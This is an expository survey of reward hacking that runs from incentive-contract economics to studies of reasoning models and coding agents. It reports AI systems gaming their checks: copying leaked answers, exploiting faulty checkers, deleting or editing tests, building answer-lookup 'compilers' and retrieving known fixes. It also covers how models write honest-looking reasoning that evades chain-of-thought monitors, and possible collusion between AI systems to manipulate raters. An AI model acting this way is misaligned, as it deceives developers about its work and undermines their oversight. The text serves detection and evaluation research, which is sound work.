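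*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives examples of neglect and faking from schools. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the test. That would be neglect, because pupils really would get better at basic skills. The article also mentions a case of faking, in which a geography teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

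In their model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, written together as t, at a personal cost C(t). The employer gains B(t) but may not be able to observe it. What the employer sees is a set of signals,

x = μ(t) + ε,

where μ(t) is the effect of effort on the signals and ε is random noise. The wage is αᵀx + β, in which α sets the payment per unit of each signal and β is a fixed amount. To an agent who dislikes risk, the job is worth

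αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

The last term is the burden of an uncertain wage, where r measures how much she dislikes risk and Σ describes the noise. Only the first and third terms depend on her effort, so she chooses t to maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t), which does not include the employer's gain, B. The signals may also respond to activities the employer does not want, such as manipulating the accounts, so the model covers faking as well as neglect.

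Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage willingly works 30 hours a week, 15 on basic skills and 15 on creative thinking. Pupils need both, so let the value of her work be the product of the hours, 15 × 15 = 225. Both kinds of teaching tire her equally. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, basic skills pay better per hour than creative thinking, so she moves all her time to basic skills. She might work 40 hours in total, but the value of her work would fall to 40 × 0 = 0.

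The result depends on the worker's willingness to do useful work without a bonus. A language model can be similar, since it has many useful behaviours before RLHF begins. If training on a rating would weaken those behaviours, developers may do better to leave that rating out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure. They also note that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. Similarly, a developer who can't measure an assistant's candour could still encourage it by no longer rewarding flattery.

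Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it imposes. A training process is not risk-averse, so distortion is more relevant here. Suppose that an answer is worth 0.8 for each unit of effort on correctness and 0.2 for each unit on persuasiveness, and that each kind of effort carries a penalty equal to half its square. If the reward used these weights, the optimiser would put 0.8 units of effort into correctness and 0.2 into persuasiveness. The value would be 0.68 and the total penalty 0.34, for a net value of 0.34.

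If the raters' weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the optimiser puts in those same amounts, for a value of 0.44 and a cost of 0.26. The net value is 0.18, just over half of what it could have been.

Scaling the reward up or down hardly helps, because the weights point in the wrong direction and scaling doesn't change their direction. The best adjustment is to multiply both weights by about 0.85, which raises the net value only to 0.186. If θ is the angle between the true weights and the rated ones, scaling can achieve at most cos²θ of the ideal. Here θ is about 42 degrees, so the maximum is 55%.

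In this example persuasiveness has some value, perhaps because a well-argued answer is easier to learn from. The rating distorts the mix, but nobody fakes anything. If persuasiveness had no value and only made answers look correct, the same effort would leave a net value of 0.06.

### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build on Holmstrom and Milgrom to argue that any optimised AI agent will neglect the qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural outcome rather than a bug that developers can fix.

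Their main proof starts from four axioms. The quality of a task has at least two dimensions, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its resources are limited. Each quality improves with the effort put into it, at a diminishing rate. Let w_i be the designer's weight on quality i and r_i its weight in the evaluation. Wang and Huang assume that the agent acts as if its weight on that quality were

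λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w_i if it does not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own aims, drives behaviour. The *distortion index*, D_i, is the agent's weight divided by the designer's. Developers could estimate it before release, because they can calculate how a reward model's score responds to each quality.

Given these weights, the argument for neglect is sound, provided that every quality gets some effort. The qualities outside the evaluation have the lowest index, so if the agent put more than the ideal effort into one of them, it would also put more than the ideal into every other quality and exceed its budget. It therefore puts less than the ideal into them.

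The weak step is inferring that an evaluation with fewer dimensions gives some qualities no weight. A score equal to 0.8 times correctness plus 0.2 times persuasiveness is a single number covering two qualities, so it satisfies the axiom. It also equals the true value in the earlier example, so maximising it gives the best possible result. Wang and Huang answer the objection that one overall score might cover everything by arguing that a single number discards most of the information and leaves the agent's behaviour uncontrolled in every direction that does not change the score. But if the score tracks the true value, those directions do not change the true value either.

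Neglect therefore occurs when a score leaves out something valuable, which a finite score does not necessarily do. In practice the omission is very likely, because nobody knows how to write down everything that makes an answer valuable. Better evaluation can reduce the problem, since it comes from limits in designers' knowledge.

The index is also less informative than Wang and Huang claim. A covered quality with an index above 1 can get too little effort, though they say it gets too much. Suppose that accuracy, tone and candour each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation gives them weights of 2, 10 and 0. With λ at one half, the agent's weights are 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. Accuracy gets 7%, tone 92% and candour 1%, when each should get a third. Accuracy gets far too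 little effort despite its index of 1.5, because tone takes most of the budget.

Even a correct version of the theorem would cover only the neglect of qualities that the evaluation misses. In the model, a quality improves only through effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures the covered qualities accurately, so an agent cannot do the equivalent of inventing a statistic to make a wrong answer look right. Wang and Huang discuss agents that make their work harder to evaluate, and suggest that this becomes worthwhile for the agent above some level of capability, but they present this as a conjecture with an incomplete proof.

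Wang and Huang also consider agents that use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Their fifth axiom is that useful combinations of tools create new qualities to evaluate, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose every pair of tools adds one quality. Five tools then give 5 + 10 = 15 qualities, and twenty give 20 + 190 = 210. A developer who writes three checks per tool covers all 15 in the first case but only 60 of the 210 in the second. Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of reward hacking grows without limit. But this count weights all qualities equally, and the 150 unchecked ones may matter very little or a great deal.

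### Advising the rater

One way to make ratings harder to exploit is to give the rater a helper, usually another AI system, that points out errors or attempts at manipulation in the answer. Ward and colleagues argue that this may make deception harder but does not remove the incentive, because the answer still affects the rating through what the rater believes. The assistant also gains an incentive to deceive the helper. In a worse case, the two systems might cooperate to manipulate the rater if doing so served the goals each had learned.

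The graph shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and a helper can change which strategy scores higher without removing any arrows from the graph. Suppose a correct answer convinces 80% of raters and a bluff convinces 65%, but the extra effort of finding the correct answer takes 20 points off its score. The bluff then scores higher, by 65 to 60. If a helper exposes enough bluffs to bring their success rate down to 40%, the correct answer scores higher, by 60 to 40.

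How much helpers achieve in practice depends on whether they catch errors people miss. Wen and colleagues note that most work on these methods has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

A rater could also consult a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one on a model trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. The probe scored 99.3% at telling flawed programs from sound ones, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own model and found it little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model rewarded for convincing arguments need not represent its wrong answers as wrong, so the probe would have no such knowledge to detect. The criticisms of their training setup apply to this result too.

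### Ignoring the path through the rater

Another approach changes what the assistant optimises. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for effects that do not pass through some *delicate* part of the world, one that is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for. To score an action, the training process sets the delicate part to the value it would have had under a default action.

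The paper illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the training process scores each action as if the person were still on the path. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the default changes and the agent takes the short path, because it was not instructed to ignore the actual state of the world.

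Ward and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with penalising an agent for any change it causes in people's preferences. Such a penalty gives a recommendation system an incentive to stop users from developing new interests, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to change or preserve their preferences.

However, removing the incentive does not remove the effect. In a simulation of a recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate. Their method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but could not stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

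For an assistant, the choice of what to treat as delicate is critical. The rater's belief is the obvious candidate, but good answers also get their ratings through it. Suppose the rating equals the rater's belief, which is the average of an answer's quality and its confidence. A poor but confident answer, with quality 0.4 and confidence 1, gets 0.7, while a better but more modest answer, with quality 0.8 and confidence 0.4, gets only 0.6. If the designer fixes the belief at a default of 0.5, both answers get 0.5, and the rating provides no training signal.

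The designer needs to block only the direct arrow from behaviour to belief. Fixing confidence at 0.4 for both answers gives the poor one 0.4 and the better one 0.6, which ranks them correctly. To do this, the designer must know what the rater would have believed about the same content without the persuasion. For a single answer, an experiment could estimate this, for instance by rewriting every answer in the same plain style before anyone rates it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effect when it spans several steps, as in a long conversation, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulation.

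Rewriting an answer in plain language would remove compliments, padding and a confident tone. It would keep an invented statistic, because the statistic is part of what the answer claims, and the rater would still have to check it.

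## Reasoning models given a leaked answer

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can mark a model's answer without a human rater. Developers use such automatic checks to train *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out their working (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. The program usually checks only the final answer, so a model that copies a leaked answer gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

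In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with planted loopholes. They assume that models hack when exploiting the loophole is easier than solving the task. This is the wristband employee's switching condition, C(arb) < C(int), applied to a language model. The researchers could test it more directly than is possible in any of the earlier cases, because they chose the loopholes and could measure how much reasoning it took to exploit the loophole and to solve the task.

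The researchers were mainly interested in *implicit* hacking, in which the chain of thought looks honest and never mentions the loophole. A summary from MCML, a research institute to which two of them belong, compares such a model to a student who already knew the answer and worked backwards to justify it (*Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning*, 2026).

### Planting the loopholes

There were two kinds of task, each with one loophole in the prompt and one in the checker.

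| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Coding | The prompt includes a solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on about 24,000 mathematics problems or 896 coding problems. They kept only hard mathematics problems to encourage loophole use. They called a model a "hacking model" once it earned more reward than one trained on the same task without a loophole.

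The mathematics prompts told the models to solve the question themselves without cheating, but the hacking models still cheated, often in ways that were hard to notice. One worked out that a number n was 22 and then answered −22, which the faulty checker accepted.

The researchers used counterfactual tests to label individual answers. Suppose the correct answer is 24, the prompt begins with "24.", as if this were the twenty-fourth problem in a book, and the model answers 24. The researchers then replace the leaked number with a wrong one, such as 31, and ask again. If the model still answers 24, it did not need the leak. If it gets the problem wrong, they label the original answer a hack. For the faulty checkers, they marked the answers again with a checker that had no loophole.

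Giving a model a wrong hint is a stricter test than giving it no hint. Some models may be able to solve a problem but copy a leaked answer whenever they can. Such a model would pass if the researchers only deleted the leaked answer, but it would fail if they replaced it with a wrong one.

The test compares two attempts at the same problem, so luck can distort the result. An honest model that solves a problem half the time would fail the second attempt after half of its successes, and the test would count those successes as hacks. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues reduced this error by taking hacks only from hacking models and honest answers only from models trained without loopholes.

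A copied answer is still correct, so copying is arbitrage only if the designer wants the model to work out the answer. That was the aim here, since a model that has learned to copy is no use on problems without a leaked answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The length of a chain of thought is a poor measure of effort, because a model can copy an answer and still write a page of working. The researchers instead measured how much of the working the model needed before it could earn the reward. They call this measure TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated collection of 517 coding transcripts.

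The model first answers the problem in full. The researchers then cut its chain of thought at several points, such as a quarter or half of the way through, and make it answer immediately from what remains. In mathematics, they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that earns the reward. In coding, they sample one program and record the share of tests it passes, or 1 if it exploits the faulty checker. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this expected reward plotted against the percentage of reasoning kept. A high score means the model could have earned the reward early in its reasoning.

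With cuts at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, joining the points by straight lines gives

score = 0.25 × (½R₀ + R₂₅ + R₅₀ + R₇₅ + ½R₁₀₀),

where R₂₅ is the expected reward with 25 per cent of the reasoning, and so on. As an invented example, suppose a copying model's rewards at the five cuts are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Its score is about 0.86. A model that works the answer out might have rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for a score of 0.30. Both end with a correct answer and full marks.

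One of the real examples asks how many irregular triangles can be formed from the corners of a cube. The leaked answer was 24, and without the leak the hacking model answered 48. With the leak, its working reached −20, wrote that this was clearly wrong, and then "re-evaluated" the count as 24. When the researchers cut the working short, the model could already answer 24, even though the full working reads like honest self-correction.

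The curve records the reward from the checker, including reward earned through the loophole, rather than agreement with the model's final answer. With the checker that accepts negative numbers, a model might answer −5 at one cut and −22 at the next and still score high, because both answers earn the reward.

The researchers used the starting model's average score, before reinforcement learning, as the threshold for suspicious scores, assuming that this model was honest. The threshold would still be usable if the model copied occasionally. If it scored 0.30 on honest answers and 0.86 on copied ones, and copied a fifth of the time, the threshold would rise to only 0.41. A starting model that copied most of the time would be a more serious problem, and Wang and colleagues suggest using problems known to be free of loopholes to set the threshold.

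### Comparing TRACE with a monitor

The alternative to TRACE was a *monitor*, another language model that reads the chain of thought and judges whether the answer is a hack. The monitors were much larger than the models they judged, with 72 billion weights for mathematics and 32 billion for coding.

The researchers compared the methods by their F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really are hacks, with recall, the share of hacks that the method flags:

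F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a method flags 100 answers, 60 of which are hacks, and misses another 40 hacks, its F1 is 0.6. If a method flags only hacks but catches just 5% of them, its F1 is slightly under 0.1.

On a mixture of answers from hacking and honest models, TRACE improved on the monitor by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in coding. Separating hacks from honest answers by the same model was harder. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a leak in every mathematics problem, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In the corresponding coding experiment, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole (about a quarter for leaked answers and half for the faulty checker), TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8 once hacking began, and the monitor's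 stayed lower.

These figures need a baseline, because F1 depends on how common hacks are. If half the answers are hacks, flagging every answer gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The monitor's 0.7 in mathematics would then be hardly better than this baseline, and TRACE's 0.6 in coding would be worse. The result near 1.0 is impressive for any plausible share of hacks.

The mathematics monitor mostly relied on logical errors in the working. That helps when a model makes errors in its working and then copies the answer, but it fails when the working is sound and the model adds a minus sign at the end. The monitor did especially badly on the minus-sign loophole with the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models.

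A more capable monitor could not solve this problem completely, as a result by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, makes clear. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, and Y whether the answer is a hack. They prove that an ideal monitor that reads both the prompt and the chain of thought can be more accurate than one that reads only the prompt by at most

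√(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the chain of thought adds about Y once the prompt is known. If a model writes the same working whether or not it goes on to add a minus sign, this quantity is zero, and reading the working gains nothing.

Experiments with larger models suggest the same. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on faulty rewards. The monitors' worst failures were missed hacks. Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised two measures of monitoring by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

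### Is it a search for least effort?

TRACE works because the hacking models needed less reasoning to earn the reward, but they did not write less. In the mathematics runs that Wang and colleagues plotted, the hacking and honest models' chains of thought changed in length in much the same way during training. A hacking model could have answered almost at once, but its reward did not depend on length, so training did not push it to shorten its reasoning. The results therefore support the idea that training favours routes that need little reasoning, but they give no sign that the trained model tries to save itself work.

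In another experiment, the researchers made the leak harder to use. Instead of the answer 12, for example, the prompt might give 3 × 3 + 3. They trained a 7-billion-weight model with direct hints and with hints that took one, two or three steps to work out. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the hint slowed learning, but every version ended with a reward close to 1.

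Wang and colleagues take this as support for their premise. The result does show that a loophole takes longer to learn when it takes more effort to use, as one would expect of a search by trial and error. But a few steps of arithmetic are presumably still much easier than the hard problems the researchers had selected. The experiment made the arbitrage route harder, but not harder than the intended one, so it never tested whether the model would switch. A stronger test would be to combine easy problems with laborious hints and see whether training then favoured solving the problems.

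The largest monitor also detected the harder hints more easily, because the model had to write out the arithmetic. TRACE, by contrast, is best at finding hacks that need almost no reasoning, which leave the least evidence in the text. A loophole that took more work than the task would get a low TRACE score and be classed as honest. For loopholes that take several steps, the researchers suggest telling the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of answering at once, but they did not test this.

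### When an early answer is innocent

A model can also answer early because the problem is easy. It needs no working to add 7 and 5, so it would score close to 1 without any leak. The models trained without loopholes caused no such false alarms, because their scores stayed flat during training or, with a different training algorithm, fell. But these were small models on problems chosen to be hard for them. A much stronger model might solve most of them without working, and its honest answers would then score as high as copied ones. Training can also teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer, which raises the score because the answer then comes relatively early in its reasoning. The researchers propose checking for this on clean problems.

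Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem because a random guess among five options earns an average reward of 0.2 at every cut, even before any reasoning. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on such questions relied less on their chains of thought, probably because they were guessing.

The method also only works if the model writes out some reasoning that can be cut. In the coding task with the faulty checker, the smallest model learned to skip its chain of thought entirely, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. Some of the models in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also reduced their reasoning to almost nothing while continuing to hack, so the problem is not limited to small models.

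*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of early answering that does not require a checker. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without the hint "the answer is X". They made the model answer at points partway through its reasoning and measured when those answers began to match its final one. The median was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. Given one random run of each kind, the measure correctly identifies the hinted run about 88% of the time. On some easy problems, the model reached its answer early with or without the hint.

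However, the researchers left the hint in the prompt when they forced an early answer, so the model could read the answer from it. The result shows only that the answer was available, not that the model relied on it when writing its original reasoning. The TRACE experiments have a better control, because honest models saw the same leaks and still needed most of their reasoning to get the reward. Shen and colleagues also supplied the hints only in the prompt, so their experiment does not show what a model learns to do when trained with a reward.

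### A second trial of TRACE

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The lead researcher on TRACE took part, so it is not independent, but it aims to show that another method is better. For each answer, this method calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. It sorts the gradients into two groups, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the hacks. The table gives approximate F1 scores.

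| Task | TRACE | Monitor | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early in training | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 | 0.75 at step 10 |
| Coding | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Multiple-choice logic questions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

TRACE again beat the monitor and again scored about 0.6 in coding. Its mathematics score was far below the earlier result near 1.0, probably because the earlier evaluation began only after the hacking model had overtaken the honest one, whereas the new one included checkpoints where hacking was just emerging. Developers would most like to catch hacking at that early stage.

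The high proportion of hacks later in training again makes the scores hard to interpret. By step 300 of the coding run, 81% of the answers were hacks. Flagging every answer in a set with that proportion would give an F1 of 0.90 for detecting hacks, which is higher than the score of any of the three methods.

The experiments also measured how much training with the leaks reduced the rate of genuinely correct answers, meaning answers that survived the wrong-hint test. In mathematics, the rate was 48.4% for a model trained on clean problems and 5.7% for one trained with the leaks. In coding, the rates were 36.5% and 16.2%. The lower rates partly reflect models copying wrong hints, not only a loss of ability.

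Wang, Pham and colleagues then tried to repair partly trained models by training them further on correct answers that looked honest. In mathematics, choosing the answers by TRACE gave 35.0%, compared with 32.0% for choosing correct answers at random. In coding, TRACE gave 15.4%, slightly worse than 15.9% for random choice. Choosing by gradients gave 37.1% in mathematics and 23.3% in coding. A method can therefore detect hacks better than a monitor and still be too inaccurate to clean up training data.

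The original study had also tried to find an unknown loophole with TRACE. The researchers sorted answers into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them, and it correctly identified the leaked problem numbers. But their instructions had already told it that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the model did not really discover the loophole.

### Training against the score

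A developer might want to penalise high TRACE scores during training because they indicate hacking, but that would turn the score into another proxy signal. Wang and colleagues expect that a model could learn to lower its score by giving the leaked answer only after its full chain of thought. They leave testing this to others.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights using the same loophole, a checker that accepts any negative number. They rewarded the model both for passing the checker and for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then exploit the loophole in its answer.

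They had more success with a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the answer. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earns more if its answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in a typical attempt. Reasoning that doesn't influence the answer earns little. Adding this reward made the model exploit the loophole less and made its reasoning easier to monitor. But the rule doesn't check whether the reasoning is honest, so a model could also earn the extra reward by openly writing "any negative number will pass" and then answering −1, although a monitor would be able to catch this.

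## Coding agents marked by automated tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs. Its developers want working code, but they usually train and compare agents by whether the code passes automated tests. Each test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A test of a sorting function might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. A function that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input would also pass, so passing is only a proxy signal for working code.

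SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from real software projects. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, each task is a problem the project's programmers have already fixed. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem. Some tests then check whether the agent's changes solve the problem, and others check whether they broke anything else.

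Tests can give wrong results even when nobody exploits them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes tests that check something unrelated to the task, or that accept a program only if it reproduces a spelling mistake.

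An agent has three main ways to pass the tests without doing the work. It can write code that gives the right results only for the inputs in the visible tests. It can alter the checks, for example by deleting a test that fails. Or it can retrieve a known solution from the project's history or the web. *One to More, More to One* (2026) argues that people often conflate cheating the checker with recovering a leaked solution. A retrieved solution usually works, unlike code that passes only because the agent cheated the checker. Retrieval is therefore arbitrage only if the designer wants the agent to solve the problem itself.

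*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of fitting the visible tests. Its agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. One agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the candidate with the best visible score, which was the table.

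### Tests that contradict the instructions

A passing result does not usually show how the agent achieved it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by altering the tests to contradict the written specification and telling agents to follow the specification. An agent that does so must fail the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

The one-off version changes a single expected result, so that a test might require 3 where the specification implies 2. The conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so the same input must give two different results. Both versions cover 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark. The SWE-bench tasks exclude any alteration that the project's original fix still passed.

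The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5. All the instructions told it not to modify the tests. The strict ones also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions and a way to end the task | 9% |
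| Short problems, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| Short problems, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Short problems, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |

Instructions almost eliminated cheating on the short problems but made much less difference on SWE-bench. They also worked less well on other models. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of the conflicting short problems under the strict wording, and the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell only from 55% to 50%.

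Letting agents end the task by asking for human help had a larger effect on SWE-bench. It cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Without this option, an agent that reported a faulty test still got failure messages and had to continue, so some of the cheating came from a set-up that gave honest agents no way to finish.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one case GPT-5 had to make a value equal two different pieces of text, so it created an object that tested as equal to any text. Making the tests read-only prevents editing but not tricks like this.

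Passing proves that the code violates the specification, but not that the agent intended to cheat. In the one-off version, an agent may have believed the test and assumed the specification was wrong, as a human programmer might. That explanation is less plausible in the conflicting version, where ordinary code cannot pass both tests.

### Does harder work lead to more cheating?

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if agents choose whichever route takes less effort, because they should then cheat more when honest work gets harder.

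This is weaker evidence against the cost account than it appears, because difficulty also makes cheating harder. An agent counts as cheating only if it passes every test, including the ones that Zhong and colleagues left unchanged. An agent that cheats to pass the contradictory test but fails three others counts as honest. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that an agent needs longer to understand a complicated program before it can take a shortcut. In any case, honest work on an impossible task never earns a pass, so the experiment does not compare two ways of earning the same reward.

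*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with both an honest solution and a loophole. In one task, the agent has to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls (commands or similar actions) if done honestly. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls.

Each task came in a standard and a hard version. The hard version took more work to solve honestly but had the same loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. Thaman measured effort by actions, whereas the TRACE experiments measured it by reasoning. The table gives results for six of the models.

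| Model | Overall success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be convincing individually, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be chance. The hard versions added work, but they also had tighter limits on time and memory, extra decoys and more hidden checks. A time limit can make the honest route impossible, not just longer. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that difficulty increases cheating, but does not show how much of the increase comes from the extra work.

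The effort saved by cheating is less useful for predicting how often models cheat. Copying the identifiers took a quarter as many tool calls as extracting them, so an agent that knew about the file and only wanted to save calls would copy every time. But even the model that cheated most exploited a loophole in only 13.9% of standard runs. Some agents may not have found the loopholes, and training may have made others unwilling to use them.

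Uncertainty may matter as well as effort. Thaman also linked tasks into chains, and exploit rates rose sharply when a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check. If an agent is unsure that honest work will pass, the expected reward for that work falls even if the effort stays the same. Suppose a pass is worth 10 points, and the agent subtracts 4 for the effort of honest work or 2 for the effort of using a loophole that passes 70% of the time. The loophole is worth 5 on average. Honest work is worth 6 if it is certain to pass, but only 4 if its chance is 80%, so the agent would switch to the loophole.

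Agents also search for loopholes that do not exist. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from three large software projects, after removing the later project history and blocking the internet. Eight still tried to recover the official fix. They typically began with honest work, then looked for later versions of the code when they got stuck. Some then searched deleted data and the rest of the disk. No model tried to recover the fix on two very simple tasks, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. More models tended to try on harder tasks.

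Gui measures difficulty by how much scores vary between attempts, which picks out tasks that models sometimes solve, not necessarily those that need the most work. Some of the searches may also be legitimate, since programmers often need to check what software is installed.

None of these searches could succeed, so they only added to the agents' work. Gui interprets them as a habit the models learned in training environments with leaks. That is plausible, but Gui did not observe the training. An agent that does not know whether the answer is available may also reasonably decide that a quick search is worth the effort.

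### Do more capable models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, draws a similar conclusion from an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without seeing whether they had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's stored history in 9%. Jain does not report whether anyone compared the auditor's judgements with those of human reviewers.

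Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

From these figures, Opus 4.8 appears to have often copied fixes it could have written itself. If 63% of its passes came from retrieval, it retrieved the answer on about 55% of all tasks. Had it been unable to solve any of those tasks honestly, sealing the environment should have lowered its score by about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14. By this estimate, it could still solve about three-quarters of those tasks. This fits the switching condition, since either copying the fix or writing it would have led to a pass. The estimate depends on the auditor's accuracy and assumes that losing internet access did not affect the agent's honest work.

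Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more. The results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, are less uniform.

| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Sealed environment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
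| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

The difference grows from one Claude Opus model to the next at maximum effort, but not from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. It also doesn't grow steadily as Opus 4.8's effort level increases.

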